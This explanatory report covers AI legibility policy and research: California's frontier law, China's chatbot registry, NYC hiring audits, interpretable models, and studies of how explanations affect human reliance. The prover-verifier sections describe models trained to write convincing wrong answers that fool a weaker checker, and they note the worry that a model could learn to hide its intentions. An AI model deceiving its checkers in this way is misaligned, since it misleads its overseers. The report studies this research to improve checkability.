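The main study of the law's first year is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the approach before the law passed. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and gives officials some power to check it. Singer and colleagues see this as a way for lawmakers to start by collecting evidence, rather than risk locking in bad rules by acting too early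 or leaving people exposed to serious harm by waiting.

It is still unclear how well the state can check what it receives. Singer and colleagues say California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. They also treat some basic choices as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. The public can't yet judge the incident reports, because they are confidential and the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027.

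Some of the Carnegie team helped write the earlier California report, so they are assessing an approach they recommended. One member has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These ties make the team's call for stronger checking more persuasive, because it isn't what a defender of the law or an AI company would most want to emphasize.

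Other states have followed without waiting for results. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that California's law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 all focus on published safety frameworks. The RAISE Act gives a company only 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS also notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### A registry that also controls speech

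China had a national registry of algorithms before any of these frontier laws existed. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilize people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, including the type of algorithm and an assessment of its risks. The public sees a short summary of what each algorithm does. The regulator published the first 30 summaries in August 2022, from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

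Several of the duties that came with the registry would be popular in many countries. Companies must let users turn off personalized recommendations, and they may not use people's shopping habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Delivery platforms must protect their workers' pay and rest. But the regulation also requires companies to promote "mainstream values".

In August 2023 the government extended the filing system to chatbots and other generative AI for the public. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The first group of risks consisted of violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the state. Others included discrimination and invasion of privacy. A model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample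 of questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it was supposed to answer.

This is quite well designed as a measurement. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. But it makes the censorship more precise, and a company that fails has to change the model. Citizens can't find out from the public summary which questions a chatbot will refuse to answer.

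Scott's conclusion that legibility is good or bad depending on its use largely holds for AI laws. Officials can use the same registry to protect a delivery driver or to silence a critic. A democratic government could misuse a registry too, by adding political opinions to the list of things companies must test for.

### What New York's hiring audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent audits of commercial AI systems, and researchers have followed it closely. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't forbid biased tools. It was meant to let applicants avoid employers with bad results, and to push employers towards fairer software through publicity.

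*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the calculation. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, so the "impact ratio" is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The women's ratio in this example is exactly at that threshold.

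Suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, so the auditor leaves them out. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 0.33, and the impact ratio would be 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, found that 83 percent of the audits lacked data on sex or race for some applicants. Under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the assumption that these people resembled the other applicants, the share was 28 percent.

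Tools that score candidates raise a different problem, because the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, which gives a ratio of 1, or no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 15 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.33. The audit would be correct even though men were interviewed at three times the rate of women.

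Auditors calculated the ratio differently. By definition it can't be more than 1, but 54 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to compare. Some audits used invented applicants, which the rules allow when there isn't enough real data. One of these took applicants' scores from a random-number generator, so it didn't test the tool at all. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same software, so an employer's published audit may include none of its own decisions.

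These are good examples of the empty audits Power worried about. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits from 391 employers, searching as a job applicant might and spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted the notice for candidates, and 11 had posted both. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, and they frequently mistook other documents, such as diversity reports, for the audits.

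The study doesn't show that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have emailed their notices to candidates or hidden the audit where the students didn't find it. Many may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has done anything wrong.

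Employers have a lot of room to make that decision. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, a company that gives a software score 60 percent of the weight and an interview 40 percent needs an audit. A second company that uses the same software but weights the two equally doesn't. An applicant can't see the weights, and the second company may have no record of them that an inspector could check.

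In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, a lawyer says several clients set their audits aside once the city adopted this definition, because they thought they had enough human involvement. The thresholds in Britain's window tax had a similar effect, but a company may be able to cross this one by describing its hiring process differently. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

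A few employers dropped the software in response. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes others that withdrew. It is unknown whether applicants benefited. No law requires an audit of the recruiters who took over the work, and they may be more or less biased than the software.

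The published audits are probably not typical either. Auditors told the same research team that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those employers had more to fear from posting an audit than from withholding it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and the city wasn't collecting it, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination under federal law.

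In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In Gerchick and colleagues' later and larger collection, 53 percent of the 116 audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are closer than they seem, because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If each ratio had the same 9 in 386 chance of being low, 51 percent of reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. Low ratios can also arise by chance when a group is small, so neither figure measures how common discrimination is, even among the employers that published audits.

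### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

Enforcement was weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law over its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The department relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It found one problem when it examined 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

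*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives a fuller account. They work for DCI, which sells these audits and so would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their summary agrees with DLA Piper's. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, citing a lack of resources.

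The department also replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, because the department mostly waited for complaints, and applicants have little basis for complaining when they can't see whether an employer should have posted an audit.

Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a bigger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

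Better enforcement won't be enough while employers can privately decide that the law doesn't cover them. The city could require every large employer to file a short statement that names its hiring software and, if it has no audit, explains why. A missing statement would then be a clear violation, and an inspector could check a sample of the explanations. The EU's AI Act similarly requires a company that thinks its system is exempt from the high-risk rules to write down its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format. They spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports and noticed employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address.

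The EU's 2026 amendments also address the missing data by giving companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). People lose privacy as a result, because a company can't measure how its software treats a minority without knowing who belongs to it.

### What compliance costs

Nobody has measured what the EU's high-risk rules cost, because companies don't have to follow them yet, so the available figures are forecasts. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the European Commission. 송 (2026), in the Korean outlet Wikitree, gives about €29,300 per system a year. The Wikitree figure comes from a 2021 study for the Commission, done before ChatGPT existed. The researchers assumed a system worth about €170,000, so compliance would add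 around 17 percent.

When the Commission proposed the law that year, it gave a much lower estimate for the same €170,000 system. Meeting the requirements would cost a developer €6,000 to €7,000, and verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. This estimate seems to be lower because it treats human oversight as a separate cost to the organization using the system and leaves out work that careful developers would do anyway. The Commission had an interest in making its proposal look affordable, while the law firms and compliance consultants who write much of the commentary on the Act have an interest in making compliance look expensive.

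The burden probably does fall harder on small companies, because some costs are the same however much a company sells. The 2021 study estimated that a company without a quality management system, the set of internal procedures that the Act requires, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. At the lower estimate, the setup cost would be €193,000 per product for a start-up with one product and €3,860 per product for a company with 50, which may well have such a system already.

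Lawmakers have responded by easing requirements for small companies. The EU's amendments simplify some duties for smaller organizations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. New York's hiring law applies to employers of any size, but it allows pooled data, so a small employer can save money by using an audit its software vendor has already paid for. Such an audit reveals less about the employer's own hiring. In California, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to write a safety framework, even if its model is as capable as those of its largest competitors.

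## Does making AI interpretable or checkable cost accuracy?

The forecasts above cover documents, testing and procedures, but a legibility requirement can also reduce accuracy if it pushes a bank or a hospital to replace its best model with a weaker one that people can follow. The effect depends heavily on the task. For predictions from a table of data, the loss of accuracy is often close to zero, while OpenAI's most readable language models need at least a hundred times the computing power of ordinary ones.

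### Predictions from tables of data

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth when data comes as a table whose columns already mean something. Complicated methods, she wrote, rarely do much better than simple ones on such data. A lender's data usually takes this form, with a row for each applicant and columns for things like income, debts and missed payments, and so do many hospital records.

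Part of her case is statistical. Many quite different models will fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. She also points out that data scientists usually train a model, look at the results, fix the data and train again, and that they are more likely to notice a problem if they can see how the model works.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is a trade secret, and it can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her collaborators used records from a Florida county to train a model short enough to memorize. It predicts another arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. The model was about as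 accurate as COMPAS. But COMPAS gets roughly a third of its predictions wrong, so it isn't hard to match. The example is good evidence against COMPAS, but weaker evidence that a few rules can compete with the best opaque models.

The generalized additive model is a more serious competitor. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, a 2025 paper on interpretable methods, compares it to the scorecards that lenders use. The main difference is that each column gets a curve instead of a few fixed point values. If *p* is the chance that an applicant defaults, the model is

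log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here *b* is a starting value, and each *f* is a curve that training fits to one column. Suppose *b* is −3, and an applicant's income adds 0.2, her debts add 1.1, and her long history with the bank subtracts 0.3. The total is −2, which means a 12 percent chance of default. Her debts raised the figure most, so the lender can truthfully cite them as a reason if it refuses her.

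A plain additive model can't represent how inputs combine, such as when a large loan is risky mainly for people on low incomes. Developers can add a few terms that each depend on two inputs, and a person can still read each term as a heat map. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), such terms substantially improve accuracy. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and co-authors call additive models "very powerful", especially when developers build each input's curve from many small decision trees.

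In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues tested a readable model, an additive model with paired terms, on pneumonia patients. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 percent of the time. The figure was about 85 percent for a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The readable model also showed that asthma seemed to lower a patient's risk of dying. This pattern arose because doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, some patients with asthma could have been sent home and died. An opaque model could easily have learned the same pattern from the same records, and doctors would have had much more trouble finding it.

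### How large is the gap?

Broader comparisons mostly support Rudin's view. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of datasets. Hand measured power as the improvement over always guessing the most common outcome. Suppose 200 of 1,000 borrowers default, so that guessing "will repay" every time produces 200 mistakes. If the best complex model makes 120 mistakes, it avoids 80. A simple model with 90 percent of its power avoids 72 and makes 128. Eight extra mistakes per thousand borrowers may be acceptable for a model people can read, though they would add up to a large number for a national lender.

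Hand published those results in 2006. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven newer additive models with seven other common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data. This is more direct evidence for Rudin's position, though 20 datasets is a small sample, and a model with good average accuracy can still be much less accurate on one of them.

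Opaque models have also improved. Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, reported that a neural network they had pretrained on millions of artificial tables beat the best older methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. If additive models only matched those older methods, they may now be somewhat less accurate than the best opaque models.

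A much larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and reported an "interpretability tax". The term refers to extra training time, not lost accuracy. Training takes longest for methods designed to keep the model small, such as those that search for the best possible short decision tree. This uses more of the developer's computing time but doesn't harm the people the model assesses. Because all 16 methods count as interpretable, the study doesn't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by giving up an opaque model.

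The study is more useful to someone who has already decided on an interpretable model. For predicting a quantity, such as the length of a hospital stay, additive models built from small trees did consistently well. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did too. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, no method was reliably best, and Billa and colleagues couldn't predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best. A lender would have to try several. The researchers removed incomplete rows and left out datasets with too many gaps, so their results may not apply to messy medical records.

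Rudin proposed a rule that suits this evidence. An organization couldn't use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performed equally well. A milder version would require the organization to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The milder rule seems clearly worthwhile for lending and similar uses, because it takes little effort and replaces a general argument about accuracy with a measurement on the organization's own data. However, a company that wants to keep its opaque model has a reason to train the alternative badly, so an auditor would need to be able to repeat the comparison.

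### Language models that people can read

These results don't carry over to text or images. The columns of a table mean something before training starts, but a single pixel or word fragment means little by itself. A neural network has to build concepts from these inputs, and it usually spreads each concept across many weights. Several groups have tried to train language models whose internals are easier to interpret.

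OpenAI researchers trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This left each unit with few enough connections for a person to trace. To find the parts that perform a particular task, the researchers froze as many units as they could at their average values without spoiling the model's performance. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

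One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The diagram of the whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

Understanding a circuit can also let researchers predict a model's mistakes. Another circuit judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did when they tested one. The same method also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

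This is much more than a post-hoc explanation can offer, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Interpreting each circuit by hand also took about a day of a researcher's time. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which may speed up interpretation but doesn't reduce the computing power needed for training.

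### Cheaper designs that reveal less

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, reduce the loss of accuracy by limiting a model's activity instead of its weights. At each layer, a bottleneck lets only a few features from a very large set be active at once. Storing that many features at every layer would normally take too much memory, so the model computes each one from its index number with a formula.

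Their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needed 6.7 times as much text as an ordinary model to predict equally well. Each piece of text also took 1.22 times as long to process, so training took about 8 times as long overall. A model with 205 million parameters needed 9.4 times as much text and 1.47 times as long to process each piece, so training took about 14 times as long.

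The overhead seems to shrink as models grow, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. The ordinary models were also barely trained. The larger one was trained on 3 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which is about two per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb is 20. Matching a fully trained model could take more or less than 8 times as much. The bottleneck also covers only one of the two main parts of each layer. The other part, attention, moves information between words and is as hard to read as before.

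Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, reports a much smaller loss of accuracy in a larger model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Just before the model produces its output, its internal state passes through a module containing more than 33,000 labelled concepts. The score for each possible word is the sum of contributions from these concepts, from unlabelled concepts that the model learned, and from a remainder. A reader can see which concepts favoured a particular word.

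The module makes up about 89 percent of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 percent of Steerling, because the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the model grows. Steerling's average score on standard tests was within about 10 percent of the scores of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

That is encouraging, but Steerling exposes much less than OpenAI's sparse models do. A reader can see which concepts contributed to a word, but the network that activates those concepts is still opaque. The remainder, which nobody can interpret, made up about 12 percent of the contribution to the word scores. The developers kept it because the model did noticeably worse without it.

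Madsen and colleagues also use curves fitted to much smaller models to argue that the cost doesn't grow with scale. Taken literally, the curves show interpretable models improving faster than ordinary ones as computing power increases. Madsen's team thinks this is because the long list of concepts holds back the smallest models, so the curves are a poor guide to the cost at large sizes. Training Steerling took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. Nobody has shown that the approach works for the models that law covers.

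The table compares these designs.

| Design | Size | What a person can read | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Whole circuits for simple coding tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power, in training and in use |
| Bottlenecks (Mack and colleagues) | 205 million parameters | Features entering one part of each layer | About 14 times the training cost |
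| Bottlenecks (Mack and colleagues) | 1.3 billion parameters | Features entering one part of each layer | About 8 times the training cost |
| Concept module (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | Concepts that feed into each word | Scores within about 10 percent of models trained with 2 to 16 times the computing power |

The interpretable designs that lose less accuracy also reveal less. If a law required only that language models be interpretable, developers would have good reason to choose the qualifying design that lost the least accuracy. The law would therefore need to specify which part of the computation someone must be able to read and what they need to learn from it.

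Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, reports no loss of quality at all compared with a conventional model. The units in this design work like logical tests, such as "A and B" or "A and not B", and each input to a test has a value between 0 and 1. A value near either end is easy to read as "absent" or "present", so Oskin penalized values in the middle. For a value *v* with average μ, the average penalty is

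average of *v*(1 − *v*) = μ(1 − μ) − variance of *v*

The penalty is zero if the value switches cleanly between 0 and 1, as Oskin wanted, but also if the value is stuck at 0 or 1 whatever the input. When the penalty was too strong, training produced stuck values, which were easier to reach but carried no information about the input. This is an example of Goodhart's law, though nobody was trying to cheat. Oskin fixed the problem by also requiring each value to vary with the input. In the finished model, 78 percent of the values in one main part of each layer passed the legibility test, though only about half of them matched a recognizable category of words.

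### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

People can sometimes check an answer without understanding the system that produced it. A teacher can mark a proof without knowing how the pupil thought of it, as long as the steps are clear. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "legibility" in this narrower sense, to mean written reasoning that is clear and easy to check.

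Researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

They then tried a prover-verifier game. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a small one that scores them, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The researchers need problems with known answers, and they use half of them to train each model. A round works like this:

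1. The verifier trains on a mixture of right and wrong solutions and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training material. Both models then start again from their original versions for the next round.

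The aim is completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a sneaky prover of the same kind could write. Both are needed because a verifier could be sound but useless by rejecting everything, or accept every correct solution by accepting the wrong ones too. Neural networks can't achieve either property perfectly, so the researchers looked for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and is hard to fool.

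Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only the small model as a verifier. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust. The method also produces a model trained to write convincing wrong answers. In a pilot test with some design flaws, the contractors got worse at catching that model's mistakes.

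The helpful prover got about 60 percent of problems right, compared with 80 percent for the model trained for correctness alone. This loss is called the legibility tax. Whether it is acceptable depends on how many of the wrong answers are caught. Out of 1,000 problems, the more accurate model gets 200 wrong, and a hurried reader will struggle to tell which. The legible model gets 400 wrong, but if a checker caught all of them, the reader would have 600 answers that were safe to use. Real checkers miss some, so a fair comparison would also count the wrong answers that get through.

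### Letting one model solve and another explain

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that some of this tax was avoidable, because in their experiment the same text had to help the model find the answer and convince a reader that it was right. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a clear justification. This would also avoid training pressure on the reasoning itself, which they feared could teach a model to hide its intentions. Keeping that reasoning readable incurs a separate tax, called the monitorability tax.

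Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a solver only to get right answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

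The solver got 57.0 percent of 1,024 test problems right. After translation the figure was 56.9 percent, a difference of about one problem. Kim and Lee's own version of the older method, in which one model does both jobs, got 22.3 percent right.

The first comparison is more convincing than the second. Kim and Lee used different models from the original experiment and changed several details of the training, so 22.3 percent isn't a replication of the earlier 60 percent. They also acknowledge another possible cause of the gap. Their single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, while the translator started from a finished solution. Letting the prover reason first might have recovered much of the lost accuracy, although that too would separate solving from explaining.

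The models were small and are now old. The solver and translator had 7 billion parameters and the verifier had 1.5 billion. They were used only on school mathematics, and a translator might have much more trouble with a proof that is hard to understand in any form.

Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their examples gives some reason to doubt it. The question asks for the total number of books a library lends over two days, if it lends 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator works out that 3 × 42 is 126 and then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing that it added 42 and 126. The sneaky translator writes much the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The faithful version is short, but a reader would need to see the missing addition to tell the two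 apart.

Even so, separating the two jobs is the most promising way to avoid the legibility tax, at least where an answer is right or wrong regardless of how the solver found it, as in mathematics or a computer program that someone can test thoroughly. A loan refusal is different because American law entitles the applicant to the lender's actual reasons, which a translator's justification might not contain. But an interpretable model usually gives up little accuracy in lending, so the lender can often use one and read the reasons directly from it.

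## Do explanations help people catch errors and contest decisions?

A lender that can read its model's reasons can show them to the loan officer, who decides whether to follow the model, and to the applicant. Experiments suggest that the reasons will usually help the officer little. They may help the applicant more, because she knows her own circumstances, but only if someone has to consider her objections.

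### Pricing flats with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated what flats in Manhattan had sold for. One group had no model to help them. Everyone else saw the same flats and the same predictions, but the researchers randomly varied whether the model used two facts about each flat or eight, and whether people could see its formula. The simpler model was

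price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

People practised on ten flats, learning the real price after each one, and then estimated twelve more. The researchers had invented the last flat as a trap. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the formula gave $1,516,000, of which $700,000 came from the second and third bathrooms. Anyone reading the formula could in principle have seen that this estimate was far too high.

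People who could see the formula corrected the model's price less than people who couldn't. The gap was modest. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, and about 0.35 in a repeat with 750 people and more typical American prices. There was no clear gap for a less unusual flat with two bathrooms. Seeing the simpler formula made people better at predicting the model's price, but it didn't lead them to follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, where they would have done better by accepting its price.

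Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula was distracting people from the flat. In the third experiment, people wrote their own estimates before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, the gap came back, except among people who also saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, with no bonus for accuracy, and a professional valuer might have done better. The researchers themselves read the formula, noticed how much weight it put on bathrooms, and used that to design the case the model would get wrong. Seeing how the model worked was very useful to them in looking for a flaw, as it was to the doctors who found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model. A clear model seems to help people more with finding flaws in the model than with checking its predictions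 one by one.

### What later studies found

Later research finds that explanations improve people's performance slightly on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. Across 7,706 participants, those who got an AI's prediction with an explanation scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who got only the prediction, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could easily be chance, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The kind of explanation made no significant difference.

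Even a real gain in accuracy may not mean that people are better at catching errors. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a caseworker follows it 70 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong. She rightly follows it in 56 cases and rightly overrules it in 6, so she gets 62 cases right. If explanations lead her to follow it 75 percent of the time, again whether it is right or wrong, she rightly follows it in 60 cases and rightly overrules it in 5, for a total of 65. She gets more cases right although she catches fewer errors. Anything else that made her follow the AI more often, such as a better-looking screen, would have the same effect.

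*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the share of cases people handled well by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations had about the same effect on people's willingness to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so there was no sign that they helped people tell when it was wrong.

Language models make the problem harder because they can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional chatbot. The researchers had prepared the answers with real chatbots, varying whether each answer was correct and whether it came with supporting details. The details made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

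In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people likewise relied more on the AI when a language model explained its predictions. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and people's accuracy barely changed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a task on which people got 37.0 percent right alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. Judging from its test statistics, the experiment seems to have had only about 27 participants, so the one-point drop means little. But people became more confident, even though they would have done far better by copying the AI, which they had been told was right about 76 percent of the time.

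Explanations can harm professionals' work too. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators rely on the AI more and may have led them to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

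One reason may be that people judge reasoning by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read a model's reasoning, into which researchers had inserted errors. Their trust in it depended mostly on whether they agreed with the answer. Readers who spotted an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model about as much as readers of sound reasoning did.

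### When explanations help

Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. Kim and colleagues found that when Theta's answers included links to sources, people relied less on wrong answers and more on correct ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the supporting details contradicted each other, which a careful reader can notice without knowing the subject. That result rests on very few examples, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions.

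Explanations are also more helpful when they contain something the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier studies and finds that explanations reliably improved people's accuracy at detecting deception. They did little for people judging whether a review was positive, who could already see most of what the explanations pointed out. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports more accurately when the AI provided explanations, perhaps because the explanations told them so much they didn't know.

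To benefit from explanations, people may also need to find out afterwards whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. Only ten of these had told any participants the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 standard deviations better, although that estimate was also consistent with no benefit. None of the studies had varied the feedback experimentally, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways.

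If Berger and colleagues are right, many real overseers are badly placed to learn. A loan officer finds out which approved borrowers default, but never whether the people she refused would have repaid. A caseworker who wrongly stops a benefit may not discover the mistake unless the claimant appeals. A welfare office could address this by thoroughly investigating a random sample of cases and telling caseworkers what it found.

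These results suggest better rules than "show the operator an explanation". An agency could require staff to record their own view before they see the model's. It could also flag unusual cases and link each claim to a document that staff can open. Finally, it could include cases with known errors and count how many its staff catch. That count would show whether oversight works in that office, which documentation about the model can't show.

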